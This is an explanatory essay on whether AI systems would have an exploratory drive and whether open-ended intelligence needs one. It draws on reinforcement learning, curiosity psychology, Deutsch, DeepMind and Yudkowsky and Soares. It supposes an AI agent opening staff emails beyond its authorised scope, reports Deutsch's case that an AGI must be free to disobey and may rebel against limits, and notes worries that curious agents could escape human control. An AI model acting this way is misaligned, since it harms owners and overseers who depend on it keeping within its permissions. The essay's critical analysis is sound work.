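# Exploratory Drive in Humans and AI: Whether Machines Would Push Past Boundaries, and Whether Open-Ended Intelligence Needs It

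## What exploration, curiosity and boundary-pushing mean

In the study of learning, exploration means accepting some immediate loss to learn something, instead of taking the best option already known. A shopper explores when she buys a coffee she has never tasted, and a chess program explores when it tries a line it has no record of. Humans often explore with no practical use in mind, and many psychologists attribute this to an exploratory drive, a lasting motive to seek new things for their own sake, commonly called curiosity. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, note that people call curiosity the noblest human drive about as often as they warn that it is dangerous.

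There are two questions about machines: whether AI systems would have an exploratory drive, and whether open-ended intelligence needs one. A process is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable by that observer. Human science is a fair example. The answers to the two questions can differ, though people often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other.

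Training could leave a system with an exploratory drive it doesn't need. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a chapter of the website If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about finding things out. Those desires might or might not be useful to it later.

A system could also need to explore without having a drive to explore. An oil company that pumped only the best field it knew of would eventually run out of oil, so it drills test wells. It budgets for them after estimating the odds of finding oil, and it would keep drilling even if none of its geologists were curious. So a proof that discovery requires exploration would not settle whether it requires a drive to explore.

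### Three kinds of boundary

Yudkowsky and Soares mention a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the trash. Most people would call the raccoon curious. It faces three boundaries: it does not know what the container holds, it may not be able to get the lid off, and the householder does not want it there. People who talk about "pushing boundaries" tend not to distinguish these, perhaps because a single action can push at all three, as the raccoon's does.

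A boundary of knowledge is a limit of what one knows. Kidd and Hayden describe a 2007 experiment in which Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz gave children a red box with two levers. In one version, the child and the researcher pressed both levers together and two puppets popped up in the middle, so the child could not tell which lever raised which puppet. The researcher then uncovered a new yellow box and left the child alone for a minute. Children who had seen this version mostly went back to the red box. The machine counterpart can be as simple as a program that places advertisements on web pages and occasionally shows one whose success rate it has no data on.

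A boundary of ability is a limit on what one can do. Babies push past such limits when they learn to roll, then crawl, then walk. proto.life's *Curious Robots Will Teach Us About Ourselves* compares babies with the robot puppies of French roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, which began with a few simple head and limb movements. Oudeyer's team gave the robots an intrinsic reward, one the learner generates itself, for making progress in learning. The robots skipped movements that were too simple to teach them anything or far too hard, and went from grasping toys to batting them around to making sounds.

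A boundary of permission is a limit on what someone else allows. Pandora and Eve cross one in the old stories. Boris Smus, in his reading notes on curiosity, lists drug use among the unsanctioned behaviours that curiosity often drives. A teenager might take an illegal pill, for example, to find out what it is like. An AI agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals over several steps) would cross a boundary of permission if its owner asked it to repair one program and it opened a folder of staff emails to see what was inside. The folder would be outside the agent's authorised scope, which is the set of actions and systems its owner has permitted it to use.

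People usually defend exploration as a way to gain knowledge. Nobody can know beforehand what they will discover, so anyone who wants to make discoveries has to act without knowing the result. That argument seems right, and it has nothing to do with rules. A chemist in a licensed laboratory can spend a whole career mixing compounds that nobody has mixed before without breaking a rule. A person can also break a rule and learn very little, as a burglar does when he robs the same house a second time.

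We need another premise to get from "an intelligent system must go past what it knows" to "an intelligent system must go past what it is allowed to do". One possible premise is that some worthwhile knowledge can be reached only by breaking rules. This is plausible in places, since the people who write rules cannot foresee discoveries either, but whether it holds would depend on the case. Another is that whatever makes a system try unknown things also makes it try forbidden ones, so a designer cannot produce the first tendency without the second. This is a factual claim, and only the behavior of actual humans and actual machines can settle it. The robot puppies don't help settle it, because a robot learning to bat a toy doesn't show what it would do with a toy it had been told to leave alone.

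### Exploration in reinforcement learning

Much of the technical vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. After each action the learner receives a number, the reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Nobody tells it which action is right, so it has to try an action to learn what it is worth. Each time it tries an untested action, it gives up the reward the best tested one would have brought. Taking the option that currently looks best is called exploitation.

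The lecture slides *Class 3*, from a university course on the subject, illustrate the choice with restaurants, where a diner can go to her favourite or try a new one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evening at the favourite is always worth 7 points to her. She thinks the new place is equally likely to be worth 9 points or 3, which averages 6. If this is her last night in town, she should go to the favourite. If she has ten evenings left, going to the favourite every night gives her 70 points. Trying the new place first gives her 6 points on average that evening, and she can spend the other nine at whichever restaurant turned out better. That is worth 9 points a night if the new place is better and 7 if the favourite is, or 8 on average, which brings her average total to 78. With two evenings left, the two plans are equal on average, and with three or more, trying the new place first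 is better.

She needs no taste for novelty to reach this answer. Decision theorists call her expected gain the value of information, and it grows with the number of evenings she has to use what she learns. People seem to respond to this. Kidd and Hayden cite laboratory work by Robert Wilson and colleagues (2014) in which subjects explored more often when they had more trials left.

Most learning programs cannot make the diner's calculation because they start without trustworthy odds. The simplest rule for exploring doesn't need them. The program nearly always takes the action that looks best, but on a small fixed share of turns, say one in ten, it picks an action at random. Engineers call this the epsilon-greedy rule, after the Greek letter that stands for the share. With two restaurants, half of the random picks would land on the favourite, so the diner would eat at the other place about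 one evening in twenty.

The rule is crude because it never reduces its exploration. Suppose the new place is in fact worth 9. A diner who never explores loses 2 points every evening, or 2,000 over a thousand evenings. A diner who follows the rule soon discovers the better restaurant and makes it her favourite, but she keeps rolling the dice and has a dull dinner every twentieth evening, so she still loses about 100 points per thousand evenings. The slides show that, in general, total loss grows in proportion to time both for a learner that never explores and for one that always explores at the same rate. Better rules explore less over time. One of them, upper confidence bound, scores each option by the highest value it might plausibly have, so it tries uncertain options and stops choosing those that are well tested and poor. Its total loss grows only with the logarithm of time.

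The epsilon-greedy rule explores by picking at random, which is about as far from curiosity as exploration can get. It doesn't favour a restaurant for being new, and is just as likely to send the diner to a bad one she has already tried forty times. In an experiment by Bianca Wittmann and colleagues (2008), however, which Kidd and Hayden also describe, people did favour the new. They chose repeatedly among four pictures that paid out at different rates. Some pictures were new and others familiar, and although newness did not affect the payout, the subjects leaned towards the new ones, as if each carried a small bonus. "Exploratory drive" refers to this pull towards new options, beyond whatever exploring them was worth.

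### What psychologists mean by curiosity

Psychologists have not agreed on a definition of curiosity. Most start from Daniel Berlyne's classification from the 1950s and 1960s, which has two dimensions. The first separates perceptual from epistemic curiosity. Perceptual curiosity is a pull towards new sights, sounds and objects that fades with exposure, and Berlyne found it in both animals and humans. Epistemic curiosity is a desire for knowledge, which he thought was mainly human. The second dimension separates specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information, from diversive curiosity, the desire for stimulation of almost any sort. Monkeys that work at a mechanical puzzle without a food reward show specific curiosity, and rats that prefer the unfamiliar parts of a maze show diversive curiosity.

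Not everyone agrees that diversive curiosity is really curiosity. Wu (2015), in *Computational Curiosity*, cites the philosophers Frederick Schmitt and Reza Lahroodi, who argue that curiosity always has an object and that a general wish to know things is better called inquisitiveness. *Boredom and curiosity* similarly distinguishes boredom, which pushes an animal away from monotony towards anything richer, from curiosity, which pulls it towards a particular gap in its knowledge.

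In *The psychology of curiosity* (1994), George Loewenstein proposed that curiosity is a feeling of deprivation that sets in when a person notices a gap in their knowledge or understanding. It works somewhat like hunger, in that a little information sharpens it and enough information ends it. If so, people should be most curious about things they half know, because someone who knows nothing about a subject cannot see what is missing. Min Jeong Kang and colleagues found this pattern in 2009 with trivia questions. Curiosity peaked when people had some idea of the answer but little confidence in it, and some people paid to see answers they could have had for free at the end of the session.

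It is unclear whether curiosity feels unpleasant, as "deprivation" suggests. Kidd and Hayden contrast Kang's brain scans, in which curiosity looked like the anticipation of a reward, with a 2012 study by Marieke Jepma and colleagues, in which blurry photographs activated brain regions that respond to unpleasant conditions. Kidd and Hayden don't take a side in their own working definition, which describes curiosity as a "drive state for information" and leaves open whether it is conscious and whether its source is internal or external.

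### Feeling, behaviour and function

Much confusion about machines comes from using "curiosity" for three things: a feeling (wanting to know, and enjoying finding out), a behaviour (looking, prodding, asking, trying), and the function of that behaviour, which is to learn things that help one act better later. In humans the three usually occur together, but they don't have to.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. When placed on a fresh dish, it searches nearby for about 15 minutes and then makes long, directed movements. This strategy gains it information as well as food, and Kidd and Hayden report that a network of three neurons could plausibly carry it out. The worm's behaviour is exploratory and serves the function of curiosity, but few people would insist that the worm feels curious.

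Monkeys show the opposite separation, seeking information that serves no function, at least within the experiment. In one task they chose between two gambles with the same odds and the same 2.25-second delay before any juice arrived, but only one gamble came with an immediate signal of whether they had won. The monkeys preferred that gamble even though the signal could not change the outcome. By varying the amounts of juice, Tommy Blanchard, Hayden and Ethan Bromberg-Martin found that the monkeys valued the signal at about a quarter of the reward itself. A monkey in the wild may benefit from a general habit of finding things out early, and Kidd and Hayden admit that an observer can rarely tell such a habit from curiosity for its own sake. *The demand for and avoidance of information* cites several experiments in which people also made real sacrifices to learn things of no practical use.

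A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else. For a robot whose only terminal goal is to fetch coffee, survival is an instrumental goal, so it has a reason to avoid trucks. Knowledge can be either kind of goal. Someone who reads about black holes on holiday wants knowledge for its own sake, while someone who reads the manual of a broken boiler probably just wants to fix the boiler. In these terms, an exploratory drive is a terminal goal of finding or meeting new things. *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* uses this distinction to argue that even if an AI must do the things curiosity makes humans do, it need not care about discovery for its own sake.

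The inference is invalid, though its conclusion might still be true. One commenter on the essay expects powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives by default. The commenter argues that a system must become clever before it can plan to behave curiously, and that a curiosity drive is an effective way to become clever.

### Four positions

Some argue that an intelligence must be free to explore to keep making discoveries without limit, and that it would otherwise get stuck in familiar patterns. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a capable mind can work out what is worth investigating, and then investigate it, without a drive to explore. Elon Musk has proposed making an AI safe by making it as curious as possible, but Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* disputes this approach. Others would design AI systems without exploratory drives, so that each system explores only as far as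 its task requires and its authorised scope allows.

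## The view that open-ended intelligence needs freedom to explore

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, thinks that nobody will get a general intelligence by training a program to hit a target. He argues that the program has to be free to think anything, including that its target is a bad one. A group at Google DeepMind has made an argument that sounds similar, that any superhuman intelligence must be able to make discoveries endlessly. The two arguments support each other less than one might expect, because Deutsch's is about what happens inside a thinker, while the DeepMind group's is about what a system produces.

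### Deutsch's case for disobedience

Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows through conjecture and criticism. In this view, people guess, look for faults in the guess, and guess again, rather than extracting theories from evidence. Deutsch thinks everyone does this, not only scientists. For example, someone who watches an elder cut a groove in a piece of wood and pack it with dry kindling has to guess the elder's purpose before he can copy it usefully, and his first guesses will mostly be wrong. In his view, statistical methods that update the odds on a list of hypotheses can't do this alone, because someone has to come up with the hypotheses.

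Deutsch then applies the same account to goals. A chess program's goal is checkmate, and nothing it computes during a game can change that. A person may decide mid-game to pursue the most interesting position instead of the winning one, or may lose interest and invent a different game. He writes that objectives "are ideas like any others", which people invent while thinking, criticize and replace.

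If that is right, a general thinker has no fixed standard of success, and training a program to meet one rules out some ideas, because the program can never conclude that the standard is mistaken. Deutsch says that every improvement in computer chess since Alan Turing's first design of 1948 came from confining the program's search more tightly to lines of play that lead to the goal. He thinks this is good engineering for chess but the wrong way to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means a program that can create new explanations of anything, as people can. To build one, programmers would have to give up their usual technique of defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it.

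Deutsch concludes that an AGI must be able to disobey. Introductory books describe the ordinary computer as a Totally Obedient Moron, and Deutsch wants the opposite, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application". In an interview quoted in the newsletter Scaling Knowledge, he said he would begin to take a machine seriously if it was programmed to play chess and announced that it preferred checkers, which nobody had told it about. No programmer could build in this ability on purpose, because a program that disobeys on instruction is still obeying. In Ferriss's podcast interview *David Deutsch and Naval Ravikant*, Deutsch points out that testing for it would also be hard, because an AGI might refuse to take the test and might have good reason to.

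The premise about goals seems true of people, at least at their best. But Deutsch moves quickly from "a general thinker has no fixed criterion" to "no fixed criterion can produce a general thinker". The first claim is about the standards a mind uses when it thinks, while the second is about the standards used to make it, which can differ. Natural selection made the human brain, and its only criterion was leaving more descendants. Deutsch believes that our ancestors' brains evolved for faithful copying, and that the benefits of innovation had little or nothing to do with it. So on his own account, a process whose criterion was not creativity produced creative thinkers, and it is hard to see why training on a fixed objective could not do the same by accident. He objects to evolving AGIs in a simulated world because the experiment would cause vast suffering, but that gives no reason to think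 it would fail.

Deutsch also makes an argument from logic. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files I*, an interview by the investor Naval Ravikant and Brett Hall, he says that creativity is impossible to define, because anything that met the definition would be confined to the formal system it set up. He argues, for example, that a program that knew only the standard axioms of arithmetic could never produce Gödel's theorem, which shows that those axioms leave some true statements unprovable. The example is weaker than it looks, because logicians can translate Gödel's theorem into a statement about numbers and prove that statement from the same axioms. The axioms don't supply an understanding of what the coded statement means, and whether a program could have that understanding is the point in dispute. Deutsch also holds that thinking is a form of computation and that an AGI could be a fully deterministic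 program. If so, a mind can run on fixed rules and still have ideas that go beyond them, so fixed rules alone can't show that a system isn't creative.

### From free thought to free action

These arguments concern ideas. Even if an AI must be free to think anything, it doesn't follow that it must be free to do anything, and the word "disobedience" makes the difference easy to miss. The chess program that would rather play checkers is declining a task, so it does less than its owner permitted and stays within its authorised scope. In the same conversation with Naval, Hall calls new work in physics a kind of disobedience because the physicist refuses to accept part of an existing theory. Deutsch agrees and says that authors discover how disobedient they have been when they send the paper to the referees. The physicist is crossing a boundary of knowledge, which she can do just by thinking and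 writing.

Deutsch's explanation of why human thought beats evolution even counts against the step. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), he says that evolution has to build every variant and that each one has to stay alive. An aeronautical engineer can wonder on the drive to work whether wings could be made of paper, see what is wrong with the idea, and never build the plane. A mind that can reject bad ideas before acting on them needs less freedom of action than a process that can't. It still needs some, because, as Deutsch told Ferriss, a theory has to be testable and testing it means doing something in the world. But engineers can test wings in wind tunnels, and nobody thinks that forbidding tests on passengers makes them less creative.

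The claim about goals offers a better argument from freedom of thought to freedom of action. If an AGI can revise any of its objectives, it can revise the objective of staying within its authorised scope. Deutsch writes that, short of running an AGI, there would be no way to prove from its initial state what it won't eventually think. A designer who accepts this can't promise that the system will keep the goal of respecting its limits, but can still withhold a password or cut a network cable. So the premises suggest that nobody could guarantee a general intelligence's good behaviour by fixing its goals in advance, but they don't establish that it must act freely. Someone who fears AGI could accept that no such guarantee is possible and conclude that nobody should build one.

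Deutsch accepts limits on an AGI's conduct but opposes building limits into its mind. He expects some AGIs to be criminals, as some humans are, and says courts could fine them, which would reduce their access to hardware. He also told Naval that it is perverse to call oneself constrained by having to pay for things, since payment is how people consent to trade. But he told Ferriss that trying to make a thing that can never make more than a certain number of mistakes is like caging a whole class of people, and that they "will rebel".

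That is a prediction, and the evidence for it comes from humans. Slaves have rebelled, but they had wants of their own before anyone enslaved them. An AI system's wants would come from its training, and it is an open question whether the system would resent limits instilled by that same training. Deutsch could answer that a system without resentment is not yet a person, but that would make the prediction true by definition, and it would not help a designer judge whether a particular system will resent its limits.

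Naval suggested that a parent may have to use force to stop a child from taking fentanyl, because the child may not get a second chance. Deutsch replied that society already uses force to stop young people from taking drugs, that millions take them anyway, and that a critic would have to explain why treating children as people would make things worse. This reply isn't convincing even for children, because the amount of drug-taking under a ban doesn't show how much there would be without one. It is less convincing for machines, because Deutsch relies on children trying to join the culture around them and on adults having many years to reason with them. An AI agent might carry out thousands of actions before anyone can reason with it.

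### A formal definition of open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, the paper from Google DeepMind, define open-endedness without mentioning freedom or goals. They imagine a system that produces a series of items, such as aircraft designs or scientific papers, and an observer who watches them appear. After seeing the first t items, the observer predicts some later item, number T. A loss, written ℓ(t, T), measures how wrong the prediction is. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions, where E stands for the average over chance:

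- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

If the observer stops learning today, there will always be a less predictable item further ahead. If it keeps learning, each new item makes later ones easier to predict.

A made-up loss function shows how the conditions fit together. Let ℓ(t, T) = 1 − 2^−(T−t), so that 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 a hopeless one. The losses for a few values are:

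| Items seen (t) | Predicting item 13 | Predicting item 14 | Predicting item 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.969 |
| 11 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.938 |
| 12 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.875 |

The loss rises along each row, so the series is novel, and falls down each column, so the series is learnable. The same holds for all other values of t and T, because the loss depends only on T − t, which grows as T grows and shrinks as t grows. The loss on the next item is always 0.5, so the next item stays partly unpredictable however long the observer watches, much as in a healthy field of research.

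The example also shows that the definition is easy to satisfy. An observer who has seen ten items has a loss of about 0.999 on item 20 and about 0.999999 on item 30. Item 30 counts as more novel, though the difference is too small to notice. A system could meet both conditions forever while its surprises grew by amounts too small to matter.

The definition does rule out mere randomness, a long-standing problem in defining novelty. Hughes and colleagues consider a television that shows random noise. Suppose each frame is all black or all white, with equal odds. They count this television as learnable because the observer can learn those odds from the early frames. But it fails the novelty condition because the best forecast for every frame is an even chance, so frame 1,000 is no harder to predict than frame 20.

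Now suppose somebody keeps switching the television to a new kind of noise chosen at random. Each switch can surprise the observer, so this television has the novelty that the first one lacked, but it fails on learnability. The channels are unrelated, so watching fifty of them doesn't help the observer predict the fifty-first.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. If a system keeps designing new aircraft, a mouse would find the designs novel but couldn't learn from them. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace could understand them all but would find none of them new. An engineering student could be surprised by the designs and learn from them, so for the student the system is open-ended. It also depends on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants.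 It kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training and then began to level off, so they call it open-ended with a time horizon of roughly one month.

An open-ended system also doesn't have to search everywhere. It can keep making discoveries for a long time and still overlook something elementary. The Go program AlphaGo counts as open-ended for human experts because it kept finding strategies that surprised them and that they could learn from. But researchers later beat copies of its successor, AlphaZero, with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

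### Why superhuman intelligence would have to be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues argue that an artificial superhuman intelligence must be capable of open-ended invention. They define such an intelligence as a system that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Human individuals and societies build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that could not do this would fall short of humans at one of the most important things they do.

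The claim that superhuman intelligence must be open-ended is close to true by definition, provided that invention is among the tasks. But the paper doesn't make clear which observer it means. It says that human observers must come first for safety, and that a system is no longer open-ended for people once they can't understand what it produces. A superhuman machine whose work we couldn't understand would therefore not be open-ended for us. It might still be open-ended for itself, as the paper notes, since a machine could have a much larger memory than ours. So the claim holds for some observer, but not always a human one.

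The paper also argues that training on a fixed dataset will not be enough. Companies train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, mostly on collections of text and images put together beforehand. Since the model could learn the patterns in its collection, an observer could learn them too, and would eventually run out of surprises, as with the first television. The model may seem inexhaustible to a human, but only because no human can remember that much. The paper compares this to reading Wikipedia in a sensible order, which would keep surprising a reader until she began to forget the earlier articles.

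Hughes and colleagues accept that a suitable dataset could exist, since any superhuman intelligence will have been built from some total body of data. But they think nobody is likely to collect that data in advance, because making discoveries is a skill that depends on responding to what one has already found. People rarely write down how an idea developed, including the wrong turns. A scientist forms a hypothesis, tests it, and uses the result to choose the next one. Hughes and colleagues expect the fastest path to superhuman intelligence to copy that loop.

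This is plausible as a claim about efficiency, but the analogy with the television has a weakness, because an observer can know all the premises and still be unable to see what follows from them. Any student can learn the axioms of arithmetic, yet mathematicians are still finding surprising theorems after more than a century of using them. A model trained on a fixed collection might likewise produce new things for a very long time by working out consequences, if it could tell the good ones from the bad. The paper acknowledges that a model could in principle recombine ideas in an open-ended way if it had some external check on whether they were valid.

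### Searching without a fixed objective

Deutsch and the DeepMind group argue mostly from principle, but the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested the idea. They had noticed that the steps toward a distant goal often look nothing like the goal, so a search that keeps only what looks like progress will discard steps it needs.

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a hard maze. A dead end lay close to the exit, and the correct route at first led away from the exit. One version of their program kept the networks whose robots finished nearest the exit. The other, called novelty search, ignored the exit and kept the networks whose robots finished somewhere earlier robots had not. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for the first version.

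Novelty search worked in the maze partly because the walls kept the space small. A robot could finish only inside the maze, so once the program had used up the easy places, reaching a new finishing point meant getting further along a corridor. When Lehman and Stanley opened a gap in the outer wall and let robots wander off into empty space, novelty search mostly failed too, because there was always somewhere new to go outside.

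Hughes and colleagues describe a later system, POET, that combines novelty with problem-solving. It evolves simulated terrains along with the agents that have to cross them, and occasionally moves an agent from one terrain to another. Some agents crossed terrains that direct training could not solve, apparently because they had learned something useful elsewhere. But POET can generate only certain kinds of terrain, and once its agents can cross them all, there is nothing further to discover.

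Jenny Zhang and colleagues applied the approach to software in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system begins with a coding agent, a language model with tools for editing and running programs. Each round, the system picks an agent from an archive to rewrite part of its own code, then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. The system picks high scorers more often but keeps weaker agents in the archive, and these sometimes have useful descendants. The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

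The team also ran the system without open-ended search. Each round built on the most recent agent, with no archive to return to, so one bad rewrite could spoil everything after it. The scores improved much less than they did with the full system.

This is good evidence that a search does better if it keeps options that currently look poor, but it doesn't support searching without an objective. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed test score to decide which agents to favour, and it never evaluated whether SWE-bench was worth doing well on. Deutsch cares about the freedom to question goals like that. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) adds that self-improving agents can only work on tasks where a computer can check the result, which is hard to arrange in creative fields.

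### New results from trained systems

In his first interview with Naval, from the time of GPT-4, Deutsch said that he would be mistaken if chatbots proved the Riemann conjecture, but that they would not prove it "or anything like it". The conjecture is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and much of what mathematicians would like to know about prime numbers depends on it.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later offered Deutsch another test at a public conversation on 24 September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman asked him to suppose that a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had reached the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, as reported in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that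 true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. The explanation matters to him as much as the physics because he thinks human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations. He has remained sceptical of current systems, and told The Spectator that existing large language models are not the way to achieve AGI.

Systems of roughly that kind have since produced new results. In April 2026, Franceschelli and Musolesi described how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics. The model simplified a series of expressions, found a pattern in them and proposed a general rule. Another version of the model reached the same formula by reasoning alone and produced a formal proof.

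One formula is a much smaller achievement than a theory of quantum gravity or a proof of the Riemann conjecture. But if it is correct and original, it counts against the broad claim that training on objectives can't lead to anything new. Developers commonly train a language model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that are correct or that people like. Novelty is not an objective in either stage. If GPT-5.2 was trained this way, a model trained on fixed objectives produced the formula.

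However, a formula that someone can prove is the easiest possible case for this. A proof is either valid or it isn't, so a fixed standard of success works for an endless supply of problems. Deutsch says that there is no criterion of truth for explanations, and nobody can prove a theory of inflation or of consciousness the way they can prove a formula. A correct proof also doesn't show who chose the problem or why, which is the half of Altman's test that Deutsch would examine most closely. The formula does little to weaken the DeepMind argument, because a model that learns by trying answers and finding out which work is no longer learning from a fixed dataset, and it has the external check that Hughes and colleagues said it would need.

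Franceschelli and Musolesi are more reserved about what such systems can do. They use the philosopher Margaret Boden's division of creativity into combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing style of thought, and transforming that style so that people can think what they could not think before. They accept that language-model agents can combine and explore, and they place the physics formula in those categories. They argue that these agents cannot achieve transformation because a model of human language can only sample from what humans have already said. This argument seems too quick, since a probability distribution learned from old sentences also covers sentences that nobody has written. Franceschelli and Musolesi also concede that further training might push a model away from its human starting point, and that testing for transformational creativity is an open and perhaps unsolvable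 problem, which makes it difficult to be confident that a system lacks it.

### Open-ended processes and exploring agents

In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, the preference for novelty was in the program that decided which networks to keep, not in the robots. Each robot turned left or right according to its network's output. Similarly, the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and the rule for picking from it were outside the coding agents. AdA's training favoured tasks from which the agent could learn most, but the agent itself only had to solve whatever task it was given.

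Open-endedness is a property of a process, and a process can have it even when nothing inside the process is curious. This is the main difficulty for anyone who wants to infer an exploratory drive from open-endedness. In biological evolution, the obvious case, no mutation is an attempt to find anything out. Yet evolution produced flight in the ancestors of pterodactyls, where there had been none, and Deutsch insists in Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* that the design was new and not a reshuffling of old parts. Franceschelli and Musolesi make the same observation about shells, leaves and landscapes, which people find new, surprising and valuable although no agent was trying to create them.

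The formal definition also doesn't refer to motives. Hughes and colleagues illustrate it with a research laboratory as the system, its papers as the items, and a student at another laboratory as the observer. The laboratory is open-ended if its papers keep surprising the student and keep helping her understand the next ones. Both conditions can be met whether the researchers love physics or are competing for a bonus.

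Deutsch told Ferriss that the institutions of science are wiser than the people in them. In his account, scientists are often dogmatic and resist new ideas, but a doctorate requires a student to overturn or improve on something, and the procedures of science produce the right result in the end "regardless of what the people are trying to do". If he is right about people, a designer might get open-ended discovery from a group of rather incurious AI systems by having some propose ideas and others attack them.

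He could reply that blind processes can't reach every outcome. Evolution moves by small steps and has to keep the organism alive at each one. It will never produce a species that deflects asteroids, to take his favourite example, because asteroids strike so rarely that a slight ability to deflect them would bring no advantage. People can learn to deflect them because they can explain what an asteroid is and what would happen if it hit. That seems right, and it limits what one can infer from evolution. But someone could have this ability to form explanations and use it only when an asteroid was on its way.

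Perhaps a drive to explore makes the ability work better. Franceschelli and Musolesi say that current agents lack intrinsic motivation, don't keep learning from experience, and don't act from intentions of their own. On the first gap, they say that present systems work only on outside instructions, whereas creative people usually find the task interesting in itself. They cite psychological research in which such interest improved people's creative work, and other research suggesting that people are more creative with problems they discover themselves than with ones they are given.

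That research is about humans, in whom interest also determines how long a person keeps working. A machine doesn't get bored in that sense, so it may not need interest to keep it going. The authors distinguish doing something creative, for which they think intelligence may be enough, from being creative in a stricter philosophical sense, for which they think sentience is also required. The gap they identify is mainly in being creative, and they don't claim that an agent without intrinsic motivation can't produce creative things.

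They are also wary of filling it. Intrinsic rewards like those engineers already use, such as a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, could usefully push an agent to try several ways of solving a problem. But an agent that chose its tasks because it enjoyed them might choose useless ones, or drift far from what anyone had asked for. They think such an agent could also escape human control, and they recommend working on the creativity of the products instead. Hughes and colleagues have related worries about open-ended systems, which they regard as unpredictable by design.

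The distinction between process and agent does not fully settle the question. In the maze, the archive and the university, a selection rule or doctoral regulation favours the unfamiliar over the best option known so far. When a single AI agent works alone for months on an unsolved problem, there may be no outside rule like this, and the agent has to favour the unfamiliar itself. Hughes and colleagues allow for a system that acts as its own observer and uses each discovery to set up the next, as a person does in a run of sudden insights. Such an agent needs some way to decide when to leave a promising line of work for an untried one. A taste for novelty would work, and an estimate of the untried line's likely value might also work.

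## The view that exploration can be calculated without a drive to explore

Yudkowsky and Soares think a mind could decide when to explore by estimating how useful it would be, without having a drive to explore. They agree that a capable mind has to investigate things it doesn't understand, since it can't predict or steer a world it knows nothing about. But they think curiosity is only one way to do this, and that machines are unlikely to do it the way humans do.

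Soares had already made the logical point on his own in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He also suspects that an AI won't value discovery for its own sake.

A goal is convergent if agents with very different final aims all have reason to pursue it. Staying in working order is one example. Gathering useful information is another, because it helps with almost any aim. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that enjoying the process of gathering information is also convergent.

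### A third option

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI without curiosity would not need to give itself any, because it could look into things whenever that seemed likely to be useful, without feeling anything about it. They grant that it would choose to delight in discovery if the only alternative were never looking into anything, since it might then die because of something it had never learned, but they call this a false dilemma.

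Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could seek discoveries nobody can foresee without having a drive to explore. Someone might object that a curious walker who digs up an odd patch of dirt, with no reason to think it matters, can find buried treasure, while an AI that waited for a good reason would walk past. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that evolution shaped the walker's curiosity according to what had been worth investigating. People get very curious about a strange squawking noise in the bathroom, slightly curious about discoloured ground, and not at all curious about finding a hand still attached to their wrist in the morning. A different kind of mind could look at the same history and form the general idea of information that turns out to be valuable for reasons nobody could foresee. It could then adopt a policy of always checking the squawking, and checking the dirt when that took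 little effort, and revise the policy as results came in.

Calculating whether to explore works well for odd patches of dirt, because people have dug up many of them and a mind could learn how often digging was worthwhile. It is less clear what the mind should do about something with no such record.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think a policy of exploring would work better than an urge to explore. Human curiosity is much older than science, and evolution has had no time to adapt it to science. People were long satisfied with an angry thunder god as an explanation of lightning, while the mathematics that actually explains it often bores students today.

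An AI without the drive would also have no reason to add it. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It can correctly predict that if it rebuilt itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and wouldn't want to change back. But it judges the change by what it wants now, and the change would mean fewer cubes. They say the same goes for curiosity, and compare adding it to taking a drug that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. People already open car doors without the drug, and someone on it might keep opening and closing the door without ever driving to the shops.

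The cube argument supports the opposite conclusion for an AI that already has the drive. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such an AI might well replace the drive with a more efficient calculation. But an AI that wants discovery for its own sake would judge the replacement by how much discovery it led to, and might see that it would discover less. They partly allow for this by limiting the pressure towards efficiency to AIs that don't prefer the emotional way of doing things, and by distinguishing having a drive from endorsing it. A smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes would take a pill to stop the craving, but a physicist who loves physics would refuse a pill that ended that love. So the argument is a good reason to think an AI wouldn't choose to acquire the drive, but a much weaker reason to think it would lose one that training had given it.

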